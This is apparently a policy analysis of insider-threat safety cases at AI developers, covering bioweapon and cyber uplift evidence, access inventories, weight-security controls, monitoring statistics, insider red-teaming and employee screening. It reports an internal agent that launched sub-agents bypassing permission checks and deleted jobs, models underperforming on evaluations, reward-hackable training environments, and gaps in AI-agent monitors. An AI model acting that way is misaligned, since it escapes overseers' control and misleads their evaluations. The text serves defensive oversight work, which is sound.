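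The second verdict is not reassurance about insiders, because Anthropic says in the same document that Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams that develop new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic changed the threshold from AI that can "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. The older wording is more useful for a case about insiders, because a model that helps a malicious biologist on the staff is dangerous even if it can't replace her.

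These verdicts rely heavily on expert judgement, which can account for things that no test measures. For example, several of Anthropic's testers said that the model did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. But experts can be wrong about their own plans, and the red-teamers who guided the model through catastrophic scenarios also graded how feasible those scenarios were. In an outside review of Anthropic's decision about the later model Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out that the decision depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. A developer can't easily repeat such evaluations for every new version of a model, so it will be tempted to apply old conclusions to new versions.

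Conclusions about capability can go out of date within months. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic judged that its best model at the time, Opus 4.6, could not yet give well-resourced actors uplift in producing new chemical or biological weapons. By 9 June, it said that Mythos 5 could significantly help such actors. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 repeated the verdicts on both the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds, the latter "with some uncertainty". Anthropic also treats the more recent Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, according to its Transparency Hub.

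### Comparisons with public models

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, are far cheaper than trials. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report an internal model's scores on dangerous subjects next to those of public models. For example, on the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 4.8, then the latest public Opus model, scored 0.47. Human experts averaged 0.22. A developer could present the 0.09 gap between the models as a rough indication of what its staff gain from the internal model.

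This gap should be measured between the model as staff can use it and public models as the public can use them. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5, which has exactly the same weights as Mythos 5, so a comparison that ignored Fable 5's biology classifiers would show no gap. But when a customer's question triggers those classifiers, the company's apps pass it to Opus 4.8, which has blocking classifiers of its own. An employee with Mythos 5 therefore probably has a larger advantage over customers than the nine points.

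Scores also depend on things other than how dangerous a model is. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, while its predecessor, Mythos Preview, scored 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps the graders gave marks for, and it doesn't believe the model's relevant abilities declined. A developer that relied on the score alone would have reported a fall in risk. High scores can also mislead, since a model may have seen the questions during training. And benchmarks include no laboratory work. Hong and colleagues ran their trial partly because models were already beating experts on virology questions, but nobody knew whether they helped people in the laboratory.

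### Refusals, and the version that staff use

Delaney and colleagues also ask whether a model reliably refuses clearly harmful instructions from authorised staff. If it does, the employee gets less help than the model could give. Developers publish many figures on refusals, but mostly for requests from customers and attackers. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that used jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's training) to seek help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. These results may not apply to an employee who has a plausible reason to ask.

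Employees often have permission to request dangerous material, because somebody has to test the safeguards. A model usually can't tell whether a particular request falls within that permission. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent model. A useful test would therefore use staff accounts and the kinds of explanation staff really give. It would still provide little evidence about insiders who can retrain the model, since further training can remove its refusals.

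Any evidence about capability has to come from the most permissive version of the model that the insiders in the claim can reach, with the tools they have at work. If 30 employees can use a helpful-only model, a reviewer can't use the customer version's refusal rate to judge what those employees could do.

Testing a helpful-only version can also underestimate a model's capability. In the Mythos 5 tests, the helpful-only version considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of the harmful or dual-use biology tasks. It was also an earlier snapshot, which Anthropic did not directly compare with the finished model. Anthropic thinks that neither problem changed its conclusions, which is easy to accept because it concluded that the model was dangerous. But the same problems could invalidate a developer's conclusion that a model is not dangerous, if the test model underperformed without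 the developer noticing.

### Skill in breaking into computers

Uplift matters for theft as well as weapons, because a strong enough model can supply technical skill that an insider lacks. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. A model qualifies if it can do either of these things:

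- find flaws that nobody knew about in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when somebody gives it only a general goal

OpenAI had better evidence about Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks than anyone has about biological weapons, because a tester can run a cyberattack and see whether it works. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen the answers, so it built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system with strong defences and turned them into working attacks.

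OpenAI names two ways such a model could cause severe harm: malicious people could use it, or it could take unauthorised actions on its own. OpenAI says the second danger exists during internal development as well as after release. It doesn't say this about the first, although a malicious person could be an employee. A company that owns a model with these skills could no longer rely on the ignorance of the recruiter who has never used a command line. Whether she could use the model to steal anything depends on which version she can reach and how well the company protects its weights, and OpenAI describes no test of this.

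### When a capability claim can still carry weight

For theft and covert modification, developers should generally concede that insiders have the means. For weapons and cyberattacks, a capability claim about the strongest models of 2026 is unlikely to succeed, given what Anthropic and OpenAI say about their own models. The claim can still be useful for weaker models. Suppose a developer keeps an old model for research and can show that biologists get no more help from its helpful-only version than from publicly available models. The developer can then spend its effort on guarding its new model.

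Such a claim needs an expiry condition as well as a date. Delaney and colleagues warn that many small changes to a model can add up to a large one. At a minimum, a developer should withdraw the claim and test again when:

- it trains a more capable version, or gives the old one new tools
- staff gain access to a version with fewer safeguards
- people with relevant expertise join those who have access
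- the public models in the comparison disappear or become more restricted, which increases the advantage of having the internal one
- the tests become too easy to register further improvement

The developer shouldn't wait for proof that the model has become dangerous. On 7 August, more than three weeks before the final designation, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It immediately began monitoring all use of the model with tools (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026), and by 18 August it required its strictest security for any work involving Astra. OpenAI aimed these measures mainly at the model's own behaviour, but the same rule suits a claim about staff. Once testers can no longer rule out a capability, the developer should assume that its insiders have it.

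## Evidence about access

If a developer concedes that its insiders have the skill to steal, misuse or alter a model, its safety case depends mainly on what they can access. Evidence about access is easier to get than evidence about skill or motives, because the developer grants the permissions itself. But a large company grants permissions through many systems over many years, and it may have no complete list of who has which ones.

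### Every route to a model

An access inventory lists each way a person could use, copy or change a model, and everyone who could do so. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report the access rules and approximate headcounts separately for ordinary use, fine-tuning and the weights, and to count the people who can use versions with reduced safety filters. For a safety case about covert modification, the inventory also needs to cover access to training code and data, since someone who can edit either can change the next model without opening a weight file. The table below is an inventory for an invented company with 1,000 employees.

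| Route | What it allows | Employees | Contractors and vendors' staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the standard internal version | Getting the model's help, often with company tools attached | 900 | 60 |
| Use of a helpful-only version | The same, without refusals | 30 | 12 expert testers |
| Fine-tuning | Changing the model's behaviour, including its refusals | 120 | 0 |
| Weights | Copying the model | 40 | 15 at the cloud provider |
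| Training code and data | Changing what future models learn | 250 | 5,000 data labellers |

The company can't add up the rows of the inventory, because the same people appear in several of them. Some permissions are also more dangerous when one person holds them together. For example, an engineer who can both edit an automated grader and sign off the tests of the resulting model is more dangerous than two engineers who can each do only one. The company therefore needs the inventory to list names as well as headcounts.

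A list of who has access can easily leave out programs that make backups or move files. These programs have their own accounts, and whoever controls one has its permissions too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing (permanent) access to systems that contain weights or customer data, but doesn't give the number before or after the cut. Vendors' workers are also easy to leave out. In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors, who would not have been on a list of its own staff, got hold of a key that gave access to models including Mythos Preview, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

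In February, Anthropic published an inventory of its models, grouped by type, with notes on where each group runs and what people use it for, but not how many people use it. One entry covers Claude Gov, a version for national security work that refuses fewer requests. Its users must have at least a Secret clearance and work on accredited networks, and Anthropic said it did not monitor what they did with the model. A safety case that counts these users as insiders would have to rely on the government's vetting and monitoring.

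### Policy, permissions and logs

A company has three records of access, and they rarely match. The policy lists who should have access, the permissions determine who actually has it, and the logs record who used it. Suppose the policy allows 40 people to reach the weights, but the systems accept 46 accounts. The six extra accounts might belong to two people who changed teams, one who left, and three programs. Suppose also that only 15 of the 46 accounts opened the weights in the past quarter. Some of the other 31 are probably unnecessary, and the company can remove them with little disruption.

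The most worrying discrepancy is a log entry from an account on neither list, because it means the company doesn't know all the access routes. The company should also match each use of the weights to an approval and investigate any use without one, even though it might have been a legitimate emergency.

A list of permissions can also omit people who have access or could get it. Many systems grant access to groups, and groups can contain other groups, so a person may have access without appearing by name. Administrators may be able to add themselves. The inventory should therefore include everyone who has access, everyone who can grant it, and executives who can order an exception.

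Gaps in logging can leave a developer unable to confirm what happened in an incident. The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log this employee's AI use or monitor it automatically. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents from the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this.

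Nobody alleges that the employee acted maliciously. But if an employee had deliberately misused a model in the same place, a reviewer searching the logs would have found nothing either. A safety case that cites an absence of suspicious log entries should state which people and systems the logs cover. It also helps to compare the logs with records that the same staff can't edit, such as the cloud provider's. Even a complete log shows only which account or badge was used, not who used it, as the prosecutors' description of Linwei Ding's entry records illustrates.

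### Anthropic's ten controls

Once a company knows the routes, it has to show what stops people from abusing them. In its February report, Anthropic lists ten notable controls that protect the weights of its more capable models. The report explains what each control is for but gives no test results. The last column of this table suggests evidence that would show that each control works.

| Control | Purpose | Evidence that it works |
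|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Make it slow and conspicuous to move several terabytes out | Measured speeds on every way out, and a response time shorter than the transfer would take |
| Two-person authorisation | Prevents one employee from opening the weights alone | Share of planted improper requests that approvers refuse |
| List of permitted software | Blocks all other programs on staff devices | Attempts to run harmless programs that are not on the list, and a count of exemptions |
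| Hardware security keys | Protect against fake login pages | A count of accounts that still accept a weaker login |
| Approved devices | Keep other machines from signing in to systems that hold weights | Sign-in attempts from unapproved machines |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter | Attempts to store a dummy file outside it, from each account that can read the weights |
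| Hourly sign-in for privileged accounts | Shortens the useful life of stolen credentials | Logs without privileged sessions longer than an hour |
| Separate network zones | Keep an intruder in a less sensitive zone from moving to a more sensitive one | Attempts to connect across each boundary |
| Central logging and monitoring | Flags unusual patterns across the company | Share of staged incidents that it flags, and the time until a person responds |
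| Network location rules | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved places, even with valid credentials | Attempts with valid credentials from other places |

About half of these controls mainly stop outsiders who have stolen an employee's credentials. An insider has her own security key and approved laptop, and she can sign in again every hour from an approved office. Those controls still make it harder for her to impersonate a colleague, which might otherwise let her fill both roles in a two-person approval. But a developer can't count all ten controls as barriers to an insider. The ones that directly restrict a person with valid access are two-person authorisation, the limits on outgoing data and storage, the network zones and, if somebody responds in time, monitoring.

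The usefulness of the limit on outgoing data depends on how quickly security staff respond. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is 100 megabits per second. A complete copy would take about 44 hours to leave. If staff respond to a staged transfer within three hours, they would have ample time to stop a real one. If they respond after three days, the limit would only slow the theft. Anthropic has since set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, according to its August post. This is a stronger control, but it depends heavily on the exceptions to the default, and the post doesn't give their number.

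The second Risk Report lists the same ten controls. The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six. The redactions may be justified, since a caveat could help a thief, but a public reader who relies on any one of the ten controls is more likely than not relying on one with a hidden caveat. In February, a footnote to the two-person rule had already recorded a redaction for public safety.

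Most of the ten controls offer little protection against covert modification, because the person making the change has permission to edit training code or data and doesn't need to take anything out. The relevant control is review of the changes. Anthropic now has automated review of changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. In April it also froze changes to its production training environments for about a month. These environments are the tasks and graders its models learn from by trial and error. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings, so flawed environments stayed in training for longer.

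Anthropic describes these flaws as defects, not sabotage. But a deliberate flaw would go to the same reviewers, and its author would try to make it look accidental. A developer that wants to claim its staff can't corrupt training unnoticed should therefore report how often its reviewers catch flaws, including ones planted by testers.

### Existence, coverage and performance

A policy document or a screenshot of a setting can show that a control exists. Showing that the control covers every access route requires an inventory, and showing that it works requires a test. Companies sometimes present evidence that a control exists as if it also established coverage and effectiveness. Two-person authorisation has full coverage only if it applies to every copy of the weights, including backups, copies at cloud providers and copies that researchers made for an experiment. Emergency procedures that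 skip the second approval are also gaps in coverage.

Anthropic has published figures about its monitoring of internal AI use. Its monitors look mainly for misbehaviour by models, but an employee who misused a model would leave traces in the same traffic. According to the commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one monitor reads all the extended reasoning that models produce in the most common agent tools. Another checks 25% of high-impact actions by common coding agents. The rate for traffic that fits no other category is 0.02%, and Anthropic applies it inconsistently.

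The sampling rate strongly affects whether a monitor reads a harmful request. A monitor that reads a random 25% of requests has a more than 99% chance of reading at least one of 20 harmful ones. At 0.02%, it has about an 18% chance of reading at least one of 1,000. It must also recognise the request as harmful. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had extended its monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use, so coverage should now be better. In the same post, it acknowledged that its security drive had missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, for which it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

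Some evidence also covers how well monitoring performs. In February, Anthropic reported tests of an AI supervisor that read at least 10% of the code edits and commands its coding agent produced for more than 90% of employees. The supervisor caught 91% of subtle attacks in 187 staged sessions. It also caught all 37 attacks in a set from AISI, 98% of the 46 in a third set, and the attacks in all five real sessions that researchers had edited to include one. These results are much more useful than a statement that monitoring is in place, because they show what the supervisor was tested on and how often it failed.

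The supervisor was only the first stage, and it raised around 10,000 alarms a week. Another model then discarded common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had not tested the model that discarded alarms, so the 91% doesn't measure the chance that a person would hear of an attack. The staged attacks imitated a misbehaving AI model, and an employee who phrases her own requests may look quite different. A small group of employees had opted out of the monitoring, for example because they used the tool with customers' data. A developer should check that such a group doesn't include the people with access to weights or helpful-only models.

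### The arithmetic of headcount

Each additional person with access raises the chance that at least one of them is compromised, meaning that they turn malicious or that somebody recruits or coerces them. If each person independently has a 0.1% chance per year of being compromised, the chance that at least one of *N* people is compromised in a year is 1 − 0.999^*N*. The chance that at least two are compromised is 1 − 0.999^*N* − *N* × 0.001 × 0.999^(*N*−1), which subtracts the probabilities of none and of exactly one.

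| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

The 0.1% is an assumption, and no company has a long enough history to confirm it, but the comparison between the rows depends much less on it. When a company cuts access from 1,000 people to 50, the chance of at least one compromised person falls by a factor of 13, and the chance of at least two falls by a factor of more than 200. Two-person authorisation and a short access list therefore reinforce each other, since a company with 1,000 people on the list can't comfortably assume that two compromised people are unlikely.

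Two compromised people can get around a two-person approval rule only if they know of each other and one is in a position to approve the other's request. If a system picks the approver at random from 999 other people, it would match two accomplices on only about one request in a thousand. If the person making the request can choose her approver, the rule gives no such protection. A safety case that relies on the rule should state how the company assigns approvers.

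### Shared recruitment

The figures for two people depend heavily on the assumption that people are compromised independently, but a recruiter who knows about the two-person rule has a reason to recruit two people. Suppose each person's chance of being compromised in the 50-person company is still 0.1%, but compromised people always come in pairs because the same recruiter approaches both. The average number of compromised people is still 0.05, or 0.025 pairs. The chance of at least one compromised person falls from 4.9% to 2.5%, but the chance of at least two rises about twentyfold, from 0.12% to 2.5%.

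This is an extreme case, but even a little dependence raises the chance substantially. If only a tenth of each person's risk comes from recruitment in pairs, the chance of at least two is about 0.35%, roughly three times what it would be if the risks were independent. Two colleagues' risks may also be linked because they share a grievance after a round of redundancies, work for the same vendor, or are married to each other.

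A company can reduce the dependence between the two people by choosing them from different teams, with different managers and preferably different employers. But it can't measure the dependence that remains, because it has too few cases of collusion, and hopefully none. It is therefore safer to assume that the two people collude and ask what else would stop them, such as the limits on outgoing data.

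### Approval by habit

A two-person rule can fail even if the second person isn't compromised, because she may approve requests without looking at them closely. Anthropic's *The ways we contain Claude across products* (2026) provides suggestive evidence of this. The company's coding agent used to ask users for permission before each step, and they approved about 93% of the requests. Users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

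Most of the requests were presumably harmless and deserved approval, so the 93% is not an error rate. The people approving them were also not colleagues guarding a model's weights. The fall in attention is more relevant. Anthropic saw something similar among its own staff in February, when it described their review of the agent's commands as apparently weak. It thought people probably stop being careful because the overwhelming majority of reviews turn up nothing malicious. People who approve access to weights are in the same position, because nearly everyone who asks is honest.

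Inattentive approvers can add a lot of risk. If 50 people are on the access list and their chances of being compromised are independent, there is a 4.9% chance per year that at least one is compromised. If approvers let through a tenth of improper requests and the insider tries once, the chance that she gains access is about 0.5% per year. This is about four times the chance that two people on the list are compromised. Assuming independence, inattention is a bigger problem than collusion unless approvers let through fewer than about one improper request in 40.

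A company can reduce inattention among approvers by making requests rare. If an engineer needs approval twice a year, her colleague may ask why she wants it, but won't ask if requests arrive ten times a day. The company can easily collect the number of requests per approver, the typical time to approve and the share of requests refused. These figures don't prove that approvers are careful, but a refusal rate of zero over thousands of requests would be a bad sign unless everyone who asked needed the access.

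### Tests from an insider's position

The most direct evidence comes from people who try to do what the safety case claims an insider can't. In an ordinary penetration test, hired testers try to break in from outside the company. Delaney and colleagues recommend testing insider scenarios as well, including some in which a powerful outside party, such as a foreign intelligence service, helps the insider.

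A company could run such a test by picking a role, such as an engineer who maintains the servers, and giving the testers the same account, laptop and permissions as a person in that role. It puts a harmless dummy file of the right size among the weights and asks the testers to get it out. The staff who respond to alarms don't know about the test, but a few senior people do and can stop it. The company records whether the controls held and when somebody first noticed. It then repeats the test with other roles, and with two testers who may approve each other's requests. The safety case needs only these outcomes, and describing the method would mainly help someone trying to steal the weights.

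A test in which the controls never fail only puts an upper limit on the chance that an attempt would succeed. Suppose testers make 30 independent attempts and the controls hold every time. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. So the company can reject a success rate of 10% at the usual 95% confidence level, but it can't reject one of 9%. After *n* failed attempts with no successes, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 failed attempts in a row, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

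The same formula applies to the other tests. The AI supervisor that caught five attacks out of five could still miss up to 45% of attacks of that kind. A company would need about 120 planted requests, all refused, to show that approvers let through fewer than one improper request in 40.

The sample claim about Model A allows a one in a thousand (0.1%) chance of theft in six months, and 40 people can reach the weights. If each person has a 0.1% chance of being compromised per year, the chance that at least one of them is compromised in six months is about 2%. If that person tries once to steal the weights, and 30 clean tests have established only that the chance of success is below 9.5%, the company can claim a risk of theft below 0.19%, which is almost twice the limit. With about 60 clean tests, it would just meet the limit. This calculation assumes that the annual rate of compromise is correct,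 but the company can use it to estimate how much testing its claim requires.

The 9.5% limit also assumes that the tests resemble real insider attacks, which is the weakest part of the argument. Thirty attempts by the same four testers with the same ideas are not independent. Nor do all attempts have the same chance of success, because somebody who knows about a flaw in a control may succeed every time, while somebody who doesn't may never succeed. An employee who has worked on the system for five years can wait for the best moment and choose her best method, whereas testers usually have a few weeks. The 9.5% limit therefore applies to attempts like those of the testers, and a patient insider could succeed more often.

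A clean test result is more convincing if the company secretly planted a known weakness and the testers found it. If they missed it, their failure to find other weaknesses is very little evidence that none exist. The company can also use several teams that don't talk to each other, or let testers interview the engineers who built the controls. Results go out of date when the system changes, so they should include the date of the test.

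A tester's success is more informative than a failure because it proves that a weakness exists. Over three weeks in February and March 2026, a METR staff member attacked the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to the commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. The exercise was mainly about AI agents, not staff, and it did not test access to the weights. But it is a good argument for giving outside testers internal access from the start, since Anthropic's own staff had presumably already looked for such weaknesses.

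### What other developers disclose

Other developers publish even less information that outsiders could use to judge staff access. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, covers many of the same controls as Anthropic's list. For unreleased weights, OpenAI mentions encryption, multi-party approval, detailed logging and continuous monitoring. It limits the use of unreleased models to authorised staff and regularly reviews who has access. It screens and trains employees and contractors, watches for anomalous activity, and by default restricts what running models can send out.

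OpenAI also says that internal and external assessments check these controls, including penetration tests and audits under SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Such audits provide some evidence that the company follows its own procedures, because an outsider has checked, but they don't show whether a malicious engineer could take the weights. OpenAI doesn't say how many people have access, what the tests found, or whether any tester started with an employee's permissions. It describes logging of access to the weights as "detailed", but says only that the granting of access to use unreleased models "may be monitored and logged".

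METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' policies as they stood in December 2025. METR found measures to secure model weights in eleven of them, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The exception was the South Korean company Naver. The presence of these measures in a policy doesn't establish that a particular control is in place, let alone that it covers every copy of the weights or stops a member of staff.

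Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that it uses two-party controls, checks each user's access individually and engages independent assessors to evaluate its security. These statements and the Risk Reports provide more information about Anthropic than is available about the other developers. But the most important facts are missing for every developer: how many people can reach the weights or a helpful-only model, how many exceptions to the two-person rule staff used last quarter, how often approvers refuse, and what happened when testers tried to take a model out. Without these facts, ranking developers by how well they control access would mostly mean ranking them by how much they publish. Anthropic could even rank lower for being open, since its gaps in monitoring are known largely because it described them.

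## Evidence about incentives

Limiting access still leaves some people able to do harm, so a developer also needs evidence that those people have no strong reason to. The developer can't observe their intentions directly and has to infer them from their circumstances and conduct.

### What moves an insider

Money is the simplest motive. An employee who has debts or has started his own company may be tempted to sell a model or use it himself. Other insiders act on a grievance. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), a study of past mistakes written for managers of nuclear sites, cites research on insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. In 92% of those cases, the attack followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. An AI researcher might also act on ideology, such as the belief that a powerful model should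 belong to everyone or to his own country. Even a loyal employee can act under coercion.

A foreign recruiter can use any of these motives, and one person can have several. Robert Hanssen was a senior FBI analyst who spied for Russia until his arrest in 2001. According to Bunn and Sagan, the US Justice Department traced his decision to low self-esteem, a wish to prove his intelligence, a fascination with espionage, the money, and a conviction that he could get away with it. An employer might have noticed the money, but it could have done more about his confidence that he would get away with it, because staff who know that a company tests its monitoring and responds to alarms have less reason to expect success.

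### Checks before hiring

Martin and Mercer list the usual checks on applicants: identity, the right to work, criminal records, education and past jobs, and sometimes debts, psychological vulnerabilities or links to hostile groups. These checks can reveal lies or obvious weaknesses. A safety case should describe the results of the checks as well as the process. The developer could report how many people with access to weights or helpful-only models passed the checks before they got that access, and how many applicants it rejected. It could also report who checked vendors' staff, such as the contractors who obtained a key to Anthropic's models.

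Even thorough checks assess a person only at the time of hiring. Martin and Mercer say that most known insiders turned after they joined. Leonid Smirnov, for example, had worked at a Russian nuclear site for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992, and a check at hiring could not have found his plan because he had not yet made it. Known cases may understate the number of planned infiltrators, though, since a spy with professional support is probably harder to catch than an angry employee.

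Psychological tests don't fill this gap. Martin and Mercer report that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher insider risk, but that specialists are still looking for valid and reliable predictors. They call the evidence base flimsy. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of research, is more positive, finding that understanding of some types of insider threat has improved but that significant gaps remain.

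### Continuing review

People change, so a company has to keep reviewing employees after hiring them, for example through interviews, declarations of outside work, and reports from managers and colleagues. A developer can easily document this process, but showing that warnings reach somebody who acts on them is much harder.

Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, justified suicide bombing to colleagues and superiors for years before he shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Yet every formal evaluation of him was positive. Bunn and Sagan explain that removing an officer took a lot of work, that the army wanted to keep people with his specialty, and that his colleagues knew he would soon move to another base. The army kept detailed personal files only locally and destroyed them when somebody moved. A manager at an AI company might also avoid reporting a brilliant engineer and hope that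 a transfer solves the problem. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the company passes on concerns about an employee to her next team.

Colleagues may also fail to report suspicious behaviour, even when they have a duty to. Sharif Mobley's case is good evidence of this. Between 2002 and 2008, he worked at five US nuclear plants, with unescorted access to areas outside the most sensitive ones. He told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported him, though the rules required them to report suspicious behaviour. In 2010, the authorities in Yemen arrested him over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. Bunn and Sagan describe no harm to the plants.

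In the sabotage research, 97% of the insiders had caused concern among supervisors or colleagues before they attacked. The researchers started with known saboteurs, so this figure doesn't show that most employees who cause concern are dangerous. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees worry their colleagues in a given year, and one of the 50 is the company's only saboteur. The other 49 are harmless, even though the company had a warning about every saboteur it employed.

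### Records of broken rules

Security violations are firmer evidence than a colleague's unease because a company can count them. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report whenever employees or contractors disregard security protocols, whether or not they mean harm. This is sensible, since an engineer who copies weights to an unapproved machine for convenience creates the same danger as one preparing to sell them.

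The total number of violations found is hard to interpret because it rises when the company searches harder for them. An audit of fixed size avoids this problem. If auditors check 400 randomly chosen uses of the weights each quarter, and the number without a valid approval falls from 30 to 10, staff are probably following the rule more closely. The developer should also report what happened to people who repeatedly broke the rules, and whether senior staff got the same treatment.

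Such records miss habits that everyone accepts. Bunn once visited a Russian nuclear institute where staff had to pass through two radiation detectors in the hallway to a vault, one American and one Russian. Every Thursday, work in the building next door set off the American detector, so the institute switched it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. Every insider knew this, but the institute had made it routine, so it is unlikely to have appeared on a list of violations.

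### How to read a low number of flags

Delaney and colleagues treat a low number of flagged individuals as evidence in a developer's favour. That number alone is very weak evidence, as two hypothetical companies illustrate.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees with a serious warning sign | 4 | 40 |
| Share that the company notices | 75% | 7.5% |
| Employees flagged | 3 | 3 |

A company with a loyal workforce and a good insider-risk programme can report the same number of insider incidents as a company whose programme fails to detect them. Martin and Mercer warn that organisations underestimate insider activity because they treat a lack of evidence for it as proof that there is none. Bunn and Sagan think this is especially likely in organisations that regard their staff as a carefully screened elite. Casinos and diamond mines, by contrast, expect some theft. AI developers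 recruit very selectively, so they are probably more like the organisations that see their staff as an elite.

The most direct way to distinguish the two companies is to stage warning signs. For example, volunteers could ask for files unrelated to their work, without telling the people who should notice. In 20 such tests, Company A should catch about 15 and Company B one or two.

A company can also estimate how many people break a serious rule by comparing two independent sources, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose that monitoring software identifies 20 offenders, colleagues report 15, and five people are on both lists. The colleagues reported a quarter of the people whom the software found. If they also reported a quarter of all offenders, there were 15 / 0.25 = 60 offenders, and the company knows about only 30 of them. If both sources mainly pick up the most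 careless people, the true number is higher than 60. The method also can't reveal a spy who breaks no visible rule.

The developer can also check whether it flagged the people behind past incidents beforehand, and how many flags came from colleagues. In any year, some people in a company of 1,000 will have money trouble or a family crisis, so a programme meant to detect such pressures almost certainly isn't working if it detects none.

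### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

A company that fears its screening misses disloyal employees could make it more sensitive, but it would then flag many more loyal ones. How many depends largely on the base rate, which is the share of the people screened who actually have the trait being tested for. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review prompted by the screening of staff at US nuclear laboratories, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. The example assumes a polygraph more accurate than the research suggests is likely.

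| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the sensitive setting, 1,606 people fail, so investigators have about 200 suspects for each spy caught. The strict setting fails only 41 people but misses eight of the ten spies. It classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everybody without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

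Let *p* be the share of spies among the staff, *s* the share of spies who fail the test, and *f* the share of loyal people who fail it. The chance that a person who fails is a spy is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). At the sensitive setting, *p* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16. Half of the people who failed would be spies only if the test failed about one loyal person in 1,250 while still catching eight spies in ten.

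The same arithmetic applies to background checks, personality tests and software that scores employees' behaviour. Suppose a developer used a test as good as the sensitive polygraph in the example on 200 people with access to its weights, each with a 0.1% chance of being compromised. About 32 loyal people would fail. If the risks are independent, there is an 82% chance that none of the 200 is compromised.

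Someone who failed a second, equally accurate and independent test would still have only about a 2.4% chance of being a spy. If the 1,606 people who failed the first test took the second, about six of the eight spies would fail again, along with about 256 loyal people. The National Research Council thought that combining methods should improve detection in theory, but found no serious research on it. Doctors can often follow an imprecise screening test with a more accurate one, but no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. The council therefore recommends that employers who use the polygraph at all treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, not as grounds for action against the employee.

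A pass is also limited evidence. Someone who passes at the sensitive setting has about a 0.02% chance of being a spy, down from 0.1% before the test. But the council was concerned that spies with strong incentives and good resources might defeat the test, which would make a pass much weaker evidence.

Too many false alarms can also wear out the people who respond to them. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four layers of fences at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee. Bunn and Sagan report that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and that the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them.

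The council thought that polygraph screening might still deter some violations and prompt confessions, because people believe it works. The same belief can lead managers to relax other precautions. Most AI developers in the United States can't use polygraph screening, since federal law forbids most private employers from doing so.

### Help for staff under pressure

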